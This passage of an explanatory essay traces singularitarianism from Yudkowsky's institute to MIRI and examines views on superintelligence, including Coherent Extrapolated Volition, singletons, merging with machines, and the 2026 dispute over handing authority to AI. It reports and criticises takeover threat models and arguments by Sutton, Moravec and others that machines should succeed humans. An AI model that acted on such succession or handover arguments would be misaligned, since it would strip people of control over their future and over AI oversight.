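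Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments on that essay. He expected making AI friendly to take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a group that insisted on solving safety first would probably lose the race. He also thought that people working on safety without a concrete design would miss important things. Another reader replied that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner. If Legg was right about the timing and Yudkowsky about the danger, neither racing nor careful research would save anyone, and the remaining option would be to stop everybody from building AGI. Yudkowsky adopted that position about twenty years after his change of mind.

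The story depends partly on his memory, and he warns that he is unsure of the order of events and even the years. But the 1998 message and the 2001 design support its outline. They also show that he began working on safety before the 2002 insight, which led him to treat safety as a precondition rather than a precaution.

He still wanted a superintelligence, and the institute remained a singularitarian organisation by the 2000 definition. In 2007 it made it its mission to develop "safe, stable, and self-modifying" AGI, and its 2013 mission statement still allowed it to build a smarter-than-human machine itself "as necessary".

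### Summits and a university

The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005 and began seeking a wider audience. It held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. The San Francisco Chronicle called it a "Bay Area coming-out party" for transhumanism. The Summit took place every year until 2012 and brought together academics, entrepreneurs and futurists. Legg and Demis Hassabis spoke there in 2010, the year they co-founded DeepMind. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both spoke at the last one the institute ran.

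Although Yudkowsky had decided that he was not ready to write code, his institute helped other people write it. In 2007 it made Goertzel its director of research, and in 2008, six years after Yudkowsky's decision, it supported OpenCog, an open-source AGI project directed by Goertzel. Eleven interns worked on OpenCog that summer.

In 2009 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis launched Singularity University on the campus of NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley, with backing from Google and other companies. It was unaccredited and offered short courses on fields that its founders expected to advance exponentially, such as AI, robotics and biotechnology. It encouraged students to start companies that would use these technologies to solve global problems. Entrepreneurs paid tens of thousands of dollars to attend, and Hughes thought that they came largely to meet one another and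 venture capitalists. Students could accept all of Kurzweil's exponential curves and start companies based on them without considering superintelligence.

Singularity University later became a for-profit company. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported allegations of sexual harassment, theft and discrimination there. The company is now called Singularity Group.

### The contest of 2009

In 2012 Hughes, who had been a leading figure on the left wing of the World Transhumanist Association, published an account of how his side lost a struggle for its board. He wrote that libertarians and singularitarians campaigned in 2009 to take over the board and pushed out the left in favour of allies such as Patri Friedman, a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman and a promoter of floating cities outside the control of any state. They then came to dominate organised transhumanism, he wrote, with money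 from the investor Peter Thiel, who also supported the Singularity Institute. The association renamed itself Humanity+ in 2009.

The two sides disagreed about whether transhumanists needed politics. Hughes and his allies wanted publicly funded research, safety regulation, and health care that would give everyone access to enhancements. Hughes argued that the singularity attracted libertarians because it required no governments or collective action, since technology would bring it about anyway and only a few programmers could affect how it turned out. This explains why a libertarian might become a singularitarian, but in 2000 Yudkowsky would have rejected the premise that the singularity was coming anyway, because he required his followers to work for it.

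The result looks odd given Hughes's own surveys. Between 2003 and 2007 he found that left-wing members outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one. Only a minority of transhumanists expected the singularity by 2050. A well-organised minority can win a low-turnout election, but Hughes gives no figures for the vote, so his account does little to explain the result.

### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

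Meanwhile, Yudkowsky was gathering his own following. In 2003 he had told a mailing list that the institute needed bright programmers and that he was planning a book about rationality to attract them. He wrote much of it as blog posts, at first on Hanson's site Overcoming Bias. He founded LessWrong in February 2009 and finished the series, known as the Sequences, that April. The posts teach readers to notice their own biases and to change their minds when the evidence changes. They include his account of his own mistakes about AI.

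As the rationalist community grew, it supplied the institute with recruits. Many of the visiting fellows had first heard of the institute on LessWrong. Others came through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction that Yudkowsky published in instalments from 2010 to 2015. By 2012 the community also had a training organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, which had begun as a group within the institute.

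The institute was not well run. In 2009 an intern discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique on LessWrong questioning whether such speculative research could produce measurable results. Luke Muehlhauser, who had gone from intern to executive director within seven months in 2011, made the organisation more professional and wanted it to do less advocacy and more research.

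In December 2012 the institute sold its name, its web domain and the Summit to Singularity University. On 30 January 2013 it became MIRI. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* explains the new name as a sign of the institute's narrower focus. The institute needed a new name anyway after the sale, but Muehlhauser had been arguing for the narrower focus before then.

MIRI's researchers then spent about a decade mainly on mathematics. They studied, for example, how a machine should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved, in the hope of making AI reasoning reliable enough to trust. In 2018 they stopped publishing most of their new work by default, in case it helped someone build a dangerous AI.

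By early 2024 MIRI's leaders had concluded that further AI development would by default cause human extinction, and had made policy and public communication their priority. They want an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better and can secure them against misuse.

Yudkowsky once thought laws would be useless, predicting in *Creating Friendly AI* that any regulations Congress passed would be "completely unworkable". *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) called this neglect of politics a fundamental error. Yudkowsky later told Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that he could not see how any law would delay AI for very long "on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous". The case for enforcement has improved since then,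 because training the most advanced models takes enormous data centres, which are much easier to find than ordinary computers. It will weaken again if researchers learn to train such models with much less hardware.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers train AI systems without knowing how to choose what the systems will end up wanting. In their view, a superintelligence made this way would pursue aims of its own, and people would die because they were in the way or made of useful material. The argument builds on Yudkowsky's 2002 insight that a machine can be extremely good at shaping the future whatever its goals are, and it applies to superintelligence built with present methods. MIRI wants a halt until people understand the systems, which leaves room for building a superintelligence eventually.

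### What survives

Few people call themselves singularitarians today. The Extropians' mailing list still exists, and one member says there is still a little futurism on it. The best-known organisation with "Singularity" in its name is a business. Yudkowsky's institute, which was founded to build superintelligent AI, is now trying to prevent its development.

The ideas reached many people who never joined any of these groups. In December 2009 the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, mentioned Yudkowsky and Friendly AI for the first time, so students could learn of them in ordinary university courses. Effective altruists took up the Summit's concern with human extinction at their own conferences. In 2011 Karnofsky discussed the institute's work with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and donor to the institute.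 Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic ten years later, joined their first phone call.

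## What do they think should happen once machines surpass people?

Believers in superintelligence agree that it should exist but disagree about who should hold power afterwards. Some want a benevolent machine to protect humanity. Kurzweil wants people to merge with machines, while others would let machines take over from people. The heads of several AI companies now say people should stay in charge and use superintelligence as a tool.

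### A machine that guards humanity

By 2004 Yudkowsky had concluded that a superintelligence would pursue whatever goals its makers gave it, so somebody had to decide what those goals should be. An AI trained to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiling faces. He thought a short list of moral rules would fail too, because human psychology contains hundreds of drives and an AI that followed ten commandments would disregard everything they left out. It might keep people safe by taking away their liberty.

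In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a Friendly AI should work out what people would want under better conditions and act on that. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's "volition" is therefore for box B, and giving him box A would follow his decision without helping him.

The AI would work out in the same way what we would wish for humanity's whole future "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Knowing more would correct mistakes like Fred's about the boxes. If Fred hates a man called Steve and wants to kill him, but also hopes to become someone who hates nobody, the AI would leave the murder out of his volition because the person he wishes he were would not want it. Yudkowsky added that people should have "grown up farther together", meaning that the AI should predict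 how they would influence one another, not just how each would think alone.

The word "coherent" refers to how the AI combines billions of volitions. A strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing about something specific, especially where people today could not understand the reasons. If our distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons that nobody alive can grasp, the AI should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it might well stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If human wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should shut down or call a programmer.

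Yudkowsky meant all this as a starting point. Humanity's volition could replace the program with a constitution, a legislature, a different AI or nothing at all. Two days after writing the rules about agreement, he decided they were only arrangements that humanity might adopt later. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome before the AI acted. He hesitated because someone from 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have vetoed it over interracial marriage.

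The essay contains no method for computing a volition. It also assumes that people would agree on much more if they knew more. If deep moral differences remain however much people learn, the AI will have few instructions to follow.

A machine that enforced humanity's volition would be a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to fend off any threat to its supremacy and to control matters such as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful friendly machine would qualify. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

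His main argument for a singleton is that it could solve coordination problems. Rival states may all want to end an arms race, but each fears what will happen if it stops first. A singleton could stop the race. But its mistakes may be permanent. When one state among many ruins itself, its rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, and its neighbours show that life can be better. A bad singleton has no rivals or neighbours, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever.

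### Who builds it first

Bostrom says a singleton could form if one group gained a decisive lead in AI, because that group could stop everyone else from catching up. Whoever builds the first superintelligence might therefore rule the world. This worry follows from the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a lead of a few months could become overwhelming before rivals can react. Slower growth would give them time to do so.

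In 2000 Yudkowsky responded with the Principle of Globalism, which requires singularitarians to share the fate of humanity and to let a fellow singularitarian reach the singularity first. He also doubted that anyone could keep a singularity to themselves, comparing it to a tidal wave washing across a pond, which would treat everyone alike whatever their ideology. This reassurance no longer held after he changed his mind about morality, because if an AI pursues whatever goals it starts with, the first builder decides the outcome.

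Being willing to let someone else win is more useful. In an invented example, two careful teams are racing, each with an even chance of winning, and the winner's machine has a 10% chance of destroying everything. If one team cuts corners, its chance of winning rises to 80%, but its machine's risk of disaster rises to 30%. That team values its own success at 100, a disaster at 0 and its rival's success at x.

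| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Stay careful | 45 + 0.45x |
| Cut corners | 56 + 0.18x |

Cutting corners is the better choice if x is below about 41. A team that sincerely follows Globalism sets x at 100, which makes caution clearly better, by 90 to 74.

Globalism would remove much of the danger if everyone followed it. But it is only part of the definition of "singularitarian", so the only penalty for breaking it is losing the right to be called one. It requires singularitarians to give way only to one another, so they may still race a government or company they distrust. Yudkowsky conceded that Globalism was not enough to unite singularitarians without the further principle of Nonsuppression.

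Extrapolated volition was a better attempt, because it would make the winner's identity matter less. Yudkowsky wrote that the programmers of a Friendly AI are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled enough to build a superintelligence and wise enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what they would advise an atheist American Jew who was building one. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be useless, since he would refuse. Better advice would be to distrust his present opinions and include all of humanity in the extrapolation, which is also what he would advise them. Two cautious enemies could therefore agree on the same design and have nothing to fight over.

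The thought experiment leaves out people who simply want to rule, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. It also leaves out verification. A rival cannot easily check that a secret project is writing the program it promised, and a team that doubts the promise returns to a low x.

In October 2026 Altman described three ways of governing superintelligence to OpenAI's staff, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on reporting by The Information. An international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency could inspect the most advanced developers, the leading companies could merge, or one company could get far enough ahead to stop all the others. Altman named the third option after Yudkowsky, who now campaigns for an international halt, and rejected it. He preferred international inspection, but said that OpenAI could not let itself fall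 behind in the meantime.

### Merging with the machines

Kurzweil's answer is roughly that if people become the machines, nobody has to control them. In the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, excerpted at The Kurzweil Library, he calls the singularity the culmination of a merger between biological thinking and technology. In his essay *Reinventing humanity*, he looks forward to combining "our brain power" with "our computer power". In a passage from his 2024 book, quoted by the blogger Smith, he writes that by 2045 minds will have left the skull and will run on hardware millions of times faster than brain tissue.

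Elon Musk expects superintelligence to leave people "like pet Labradors", so he has backed technology that would amplify the brain to help humans keep an advantage (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*).

The problem with merging is that the machine part would keep growing while the brain would not. Suppose the machine part of someone's mind starts with 1% of the brain's capacity and doubles every year. It overtakes the brain in the seventh year. After seventeen years it has about 1,300 times the brain's capacity, and the brain contributes less than a thousandth of the thinking. Kurzweil believes the person survives because the change is gradual, and people already survive the gradual replacement of the matter in their bodies. But a gradual change can still end in something different, and if the original person does not survive, merging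 is a slow way of replacing people with machines.

People who merge with machines may also be unable to compete. A mind that has to consult a biological brain at every step will be slower than one that doesn't, so anyone who wants to keep up will be under pressure to do without the brain.

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of transhumanism, rejects the goal itself. In *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) warns that people are getting used to a push to digitise the whole world, including humanity.

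The hardware for merging people with machines is at an early stage. In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that wants to connect brains to computers without surgery, using nanoparticles that people would snort (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). Even a good connection would be far from expanding people's capacity to think. If superintelligence arrives before the technology for merging does, people will be able to merge only if the superintelligence, or whoever controls it, lets them.

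### Machines as heirs

Other writers accept that machines will take humanity's place, and some welcome it. Hans Moravec, who gave the keynote at the Extropians' first conference, presented intelligent robots in *Mind Children* (1988) as humanity's offspring, who would inherit the world as children do. People could join them by moving their minds into computers. In *Robot* (1999) he wrote that those who stayed behind would probably not survive, because an entity that could not keep up with its neighbours was "likely to be eaten", and others would put its matter and energy to their own uses.

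Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on artificial brains, predicted in *The Artilect War* (2005) that humanity would go to war over whether to build godlike machines, which he called artilects. Cosmists would want to build them, and Terrans would oppose them for fear that the machines would exterminate everyone. The Terrans would have to attack before the machines grew too strong, and the Cosmists, knowing this, would arm themselves first. He thought billions of people would die in a war fought with late twenty-first-century weapons, but he still leaned towards the Cosmists. His scenario requires both sides to believe that no compromise will hold. Limits on AI that each side could verify would remove the Terrans' reason to strike first.

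Richard Sutton is the most eminent scientist to argue for succession. He helped to found reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, and shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for it. In a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, he urged people to prepare for it and not to fear it. He set out his reasoning to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole.
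2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that either AI or people enhanced by AI will take over. His argument depends heavily on the claim that nobody speaks for humanity, and a treaty or one of Bostrom's singletons could make that false. Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't show that succession is good. He told Patel that people could be proud of the machines as their offspring or horrified by them as strangers, and that this seemed to him to be a choice.

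The founders of effective accelerationism looked for an answer in physics. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who wrote as "Beff Jezos", and a co-author known as Bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* in 2022. They appealed to results in thermodynamics such as this one:

probability of a process ÷ probability of its exact reverse = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the total entropy the process produces, and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that scatters a lot of energy as heat is therefore very unlikely to run backwards. The physicist Jeremy England had used such results to suggest that matter with a steady supply of energy can, under some conditions, settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing and dissipating it. Verdon and Bayeslord saw life, intelligence and capitalism as steps in that direction, each better than the last at finding and using energy. They wanted people to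 speed up this progression, and said they had no special loyalty to biological life.

The equation compares the probability of a process with that of its reverse. It does not favour intelligence or make any outcome good. The Sun gives off about twenty trillion times as much power as human civilisation uses, so if the aim were to dissipate energy, no civilisation could compete with an ordinary star. Accelerationists can reply that they want energy to serve growth and consciousness, and do not value heat for its own sake. That goal is reasonable, but it does not follow from thermodynamics.

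### Would replacement be an improvement?

Without the physics and the claims of inevitability, the moral case for succession has two premises and a conclusion:

1. What matters is mind, whatever species or material it belongs to.
2. Machines could have more of what matters than people do.
3. So replacing people with machines could make the world better.

The first premise is attractive because most people would think it wrong to mistreat an intelligent alien just because it isn't human. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Musk a "speciesist" for siding with humans. But someone can accept that aliens and machines may matter as much as people without agreeing that only the total amount of mind matters. A mother may rescue her own child first even though she knows another child is cleverer. People may likewise care about particular people, languages and places, and a greater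 quantity of mind elsewhere would not make up for losing them.

The second premise depends on whether machines can be conscious, which nobody knows how to test, since a machine could describe joy fluently without feeling it. Defenders of succession can respond with an expected-value argument. Let c be the probability that the machines would be conscious, and let k be how many times more value a conscious machine civilisation would contain than a human one. Replacement then has the higher expected value whenever c × k is greater than 1. For example, if k is a million and c is one in a thousand, c × k is 1,000.

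This calculation is weaker than it appears because it compares replacing people now with never building such machines, and leaves out the option of waiting until people understand consciousness. A civilisation that might last for billions of years loses very little by starting a century late, while replacing humanity with machines that feel nothing would be a permanent mistake.

In 2004 Yudkowsky listed love, laughter, fairness and "juvenile mischief" among the things he wanted the future to keep. A machine could be conscious and care about none of them, so making machines conscious would not be enough to preserve these values. Designers would have to put them in deliberately, and anyone able to do that could presumably also build a machine that leaves people alive.

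The conclusion also has a gap, because if machines would add value, that value would come from creating them. Removing people would add nothing unless the two could not share the available space and energy, and humanity occupies one planet in a very large universe. Moravec would answer that competing machines would not leave anyone alone for long, but that is a prediction about what machines will do, and people who expect it have a reason not to build them.

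Living people have not agreed to be replaced either. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky discussed a possible way round this: if superintelligences were right to break humanity up for spare atoms, people clever enough to understand the reasons would agree and commit suicide. His later essay explains why such hypothetical agreement should carry little weight. A machine has less right to act on a predicted wish the further that wish is from anything a person now understands, and a wish to be destroyed is about as far from that as possible.

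### People in charge of powerful tools

Holden Karnofsky proposed an early version of the fourth answer in his 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute. He contrasted an agent, which acts on its own conclusions, with a tool such as Google Maps, which works out a route but leaves the driving to the user. A superintelligent tool would show people its best plan without carrying it out.

This works while people can judge the plan. Once they can't follow the reasoning, they can only approve the plan on trust or reject it, and anyone who rejects it may lose to a competitor who approves. An agent is also more useful than a tool for anything that has to happen quickly.

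OpenAI now proposes to deal with this by limiting how far AI can get ahead of people. On 30 November 2026 Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should "maximize human empowerment". They admit that alignment, meaning giving an AI the right goals, may not be enough. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying that even a perfectly aligned machine "may also be beyond our control" if it is far beyond human understanding. Yudkowsky's guardian would be a machine of this kind.

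Under the proposal, companies would agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable themselves. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text:

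perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Perplexity is useful for comparing models on the same text, but it does not directly measure how far a model exceeds people at planning or persuasion, or whether people can still follow what it is doing. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor models, but it has not said where that threshold should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

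### The dispute of November 2026

The proposal came at the end of a month in which AI companies had argued in public about handing decisions to machines. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already complained of a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines would displace people as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his view that people share this consensus because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they like it. Ball argued that anyone who held this view five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment than it has. That is fair evidence that society adapts more slowly than forecasters expect. It is weaker evidence about machines that can do everything better than people, and Ball accepts that he would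 have to reconsider if companies run by AI began to outperform those run by humans. He published the lecture on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), noting that the views were his own.

On 25 November Axios reported that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Its sources were people familiar with internal discussions, who compared this to self-driving cars, where insisting on a human driver leads to avoidable deaths once the machine is demonstrably safer. Axios does not say how many employees hold this view, so the report is weak evidence about the company as a whole. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

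Axios also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in humans.

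Rivals had already opposed a handover to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman told the United Nations Security Council in September that powerful AI should remain under human control, and at a New York Times conference in November he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei answered Axios the same day. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that more efficient decisions would not justify an autocracy. He opposes letting AI govern society but often supports letting it finish a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also wanted people to supervise AI that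 builds new AI. Axios stood by its story. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

Most of those remarks fit his distinction, since controlling a car's brakes is not governing. The economy in the 2024 essay fits it less well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, though he offered it only as a possibility. The distinction may also be hard to maintain in practice. A parliament could keep all its legal powers while AI systems ran the hospitals, wrote the software and drafted the budget. If nobody could understand that work or do it without them, the parliament's right to overrule them would be of little use.

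Amodei also attacked his critics. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as accusing rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they repeated slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic, whose shares had begun trading less than a week earlier, had commercial reasons to sound reassuring, as did the other companies. OpenAI published its proposal for limits five days after Amodei's post. The proposal goes further than a slogan, but it does not oblige any of the companies to build anything differently until they agree on a first threshold.

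## Who holds these views today?

Some of the most powerful people in technology expect superintelligence, want it built, and are working or paying to build it. Others meet only one or two of these conditions.

### What the leaders have said

Sam Altman is the clearest example. His June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* says that humanity is "close to building digital superintelligence", that the future could be "vastly better than the present", and that OpenAI is above all "a superintelligence research company" (Altman, 2025). If he meant what he wrote, he is a singularitarian as the term was used in 2000.

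He expected a mild singularity, with people in the 2030s still loving their families and swimming in lakes. An exponential curve, he wrote, "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", so people living through the singularity would find it manageable. This is close to Kurzweil's view and far from that of Vinge, who thought prediction would break down.

Altman's statements about when the singularity happens are harder to follow. In June 2025 he wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon". In July 2026 he said the singularity had come, and in December he said humanity was on the eve of it. The first two remarks are consistent, because anything that falls into a black hole crosses the event horizon before it reaches the singularity, but the third contradicts the second.

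Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta wanted to give everyone their own. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and announced that the company would have "one goal and one product". In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that AI that could learn as well as people and then surpass them was about five to twenty years away. Both men meet all three conditions, as does Kurzweil, who still expects AI to match people by 2029.

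Dario Amodei holds these views with reservations. He wants superintelligence, but later and with more care. In an October 2024 essay he wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could arrive as early as 2026, and that it might fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten. He also complained in it about AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that he has put the chance of a civilisation-wide disaster at between 10% and 25%. In September 2026 he wrote that the industry must slow down, and Altman agreed, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026).

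Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, usually talks about AGI. In April 2025 he said it was five to ten years away. In August of that year he predicted a change ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times faster. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) reports that he and Amodei both favoured a slower pace at the 2026 World Economic Forum, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

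Elon Musk clearly expects superintelligence and is trying to build it at his company xAI. It is less clear whether he thinks it desirable. In 2017 he called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and he founded xAI the same year. When he launched a new model in July 2025, he said that even if AI turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it. In January 2026 he posted that "we have entered the Singularity". These remarks do not make him a singularitarian, because he can be curious about the event without thinking it desirable.

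The investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel fit the definition less well than their reputations suggest. Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023) argues that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, and his firm has invested heavily in AI companies. But he had written in another essay a few months earlier that AI was no more likely to come alive than a toaster, and neither essay predicts superintelligence. Thiel, who once supported the Singularity Institute, hesitated when a New York Times interviewer asked him in June 2025 whether he wanted the human race to endure. In the same interview, he said that AI might be about as important as the internet was in the late 1990s.

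| Person | Expects superintelligence? | Wants it? | Works or pays for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Yes, soon | Yes, within limits | Yes |
| Zuckerberg | Yes, "in sight" | Yes | Yes |
| Sutskever | Yes, in about 5–20 years | Yes, if it is safe | Yes |
| Kurzweil | Yes, by 2045 | Yes, merged with people | Yes, mostly by writing and advising |
| Amodei | Yes, soon | Yes, but more slowly | Yes |
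| Hassabis | AGI by about 2030–35 | Wants AGI, but more slowly | Yes |
| Musk | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Andreessen | No clear statement | Wants AI as fast as possible | Pays for AI companies |
| Thiel | Doubtful | Unclear | Has paid |

Some organisations expect superintelligence and work to delay it, including Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, and the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group known for its grim 2025 forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow its development, and wants to delay it until 2040. The group's members would be singularitarians only if they also wanted superintelligence to arrive eventually and were working towards that.

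### Why such statements are weak evidence

Executives who are raising money have a reason to predict superintelligence whether or not they believe in it. Suppose that 90% of executives who believe in superintelligence would predict it publicly, and that 80% of those who don't would do the same because investors like ambition. A listener who thought a particular executive was 50% likely to be a believer should raise that estimate to only about 53% after hearing the prediction.

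Altman's blog shows how closely forecasts and fundraising can go together. In February 2025 he published three observations about the economics of AI:

1. A model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it.
2. The cost of using AI of a given quality falls about tenfold every year.
3. The value of steady gains in intelligence grows faster than exponentially.

Altman concluded that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop. His first observation alone would worry an investor, because if each step in intelligence takes ten times the resources of the last, it must be worth about ten times as much to justify its cost. His third observation is that each step will eventually be worth that much. He supports the first with scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size and training, and the second with OpenAI's own prices. He gives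 no evidence for the third, although the case for investing depends on it.

In September 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that ten gigawatts of computing power might allow AI to cure cancer. In the same post, he said OpenAI would later explain how it planned to finance its data centres, and he called increasing computing power "the literal key to increasing revenue".

Talk of superintelligence has an audience among AI researchers as well as investors. Zuckerberg controls Meta and can pay for AI out of advertising revenue, so he has less need to impress investors. But in the summer of 2025 he was trying to hire leading AI researchers away from his rivals, and many of these researchers want to work on superintelligence.

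A statement is better evidence of belief if the speaker made it before there was money to be made from it, or had something to lose by making it. Kurzweil has given 2029 as his date since 1999, long before anyone could raise billions of dollars on such a forecast. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". This is fairly good evidence that he took the idea seriously at the time, though it is better evidence that he expected superintelligence than that he wanted it. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and has said that his company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to *Who Can Say No?*. Few employees would say that about their employer without believing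 it. If 30% of people who hold such a view would say so, and only 5% of those who don't, a listener who was 50% confident that the speaker held the view should become about 86% confident after hearing it.

Warnings can also help a company, because they make its product sound powerful and because strict rules may be easier for a rich company to follow than for a small one. An executive has reason to tell investors that superintelligence is near and, since most Americans are worried about AI, to tell everyone else, including voters, that people will stay in charge of it.

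*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves for fear of damaging their reputations. Such silence makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much of the apparent agreement inside a company is real.

### Fourteen texts by executives

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) attempts a more systematic study of what executives write. Pérez-Urbina listed 19 people with power over how companies fund, develop and deploy AI: the chief executives and technology chiefs of the leading AI developers and of the chipmaker Nvidia, partners at venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, and Musk and Zuckerberg. Pérez-Urbina then searched for their essays, opinion articles and book chapters of at least 750 words published since 2017, found 32, and selected two each by Altman,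 Amodei, Andreessen, Vinod Khosla, Sundar Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman and Hemant Taneja. Hassabis and Musk had published nothing that qualified.

The "doctrine" is an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. Pérez-Urbina labelled individual sentences, for example as promising a near-utopia, dismissing a concern or admitting a risk. Each label counts for or against the doctrine, with a weight of 1 or 2, and the study works out totals per 1,000 words:

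adherence = score for the doctrine − score against it

In the study's example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that treat technology as the engine of progress (weight 2) and four that put efficiency first (weight 1). That is three and two sentences per 1,000 words, which add 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 to the score for the doctrine.

Ten of the fourteen texts both promised something close to a utopia and presented technology as the main or inevitable driver of progress. Thirteen acknowledged risks, but then justified, managed or resolved them in a way that favoured technology. Andreessen's manifesto acknowledged none. The executives differed a great deal. Both of Andreessen's texts were strongly one-sided in favour of the doctrine, while Amodei's remarks to a 2023 summit on AI safety went strongly against it.

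Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one, which Pérez-Urbina connects with the excitement and competition that followed the launch of ChatGPT. This is weak evidence of a trend, because five or more would have gone up about 23% of the time if each author had been equally likely to go up or down. Authors also write for different occasions. Amodei's second text was an essay about the benefits of AI, which would be expected to be more optimistic than a speech about safety.

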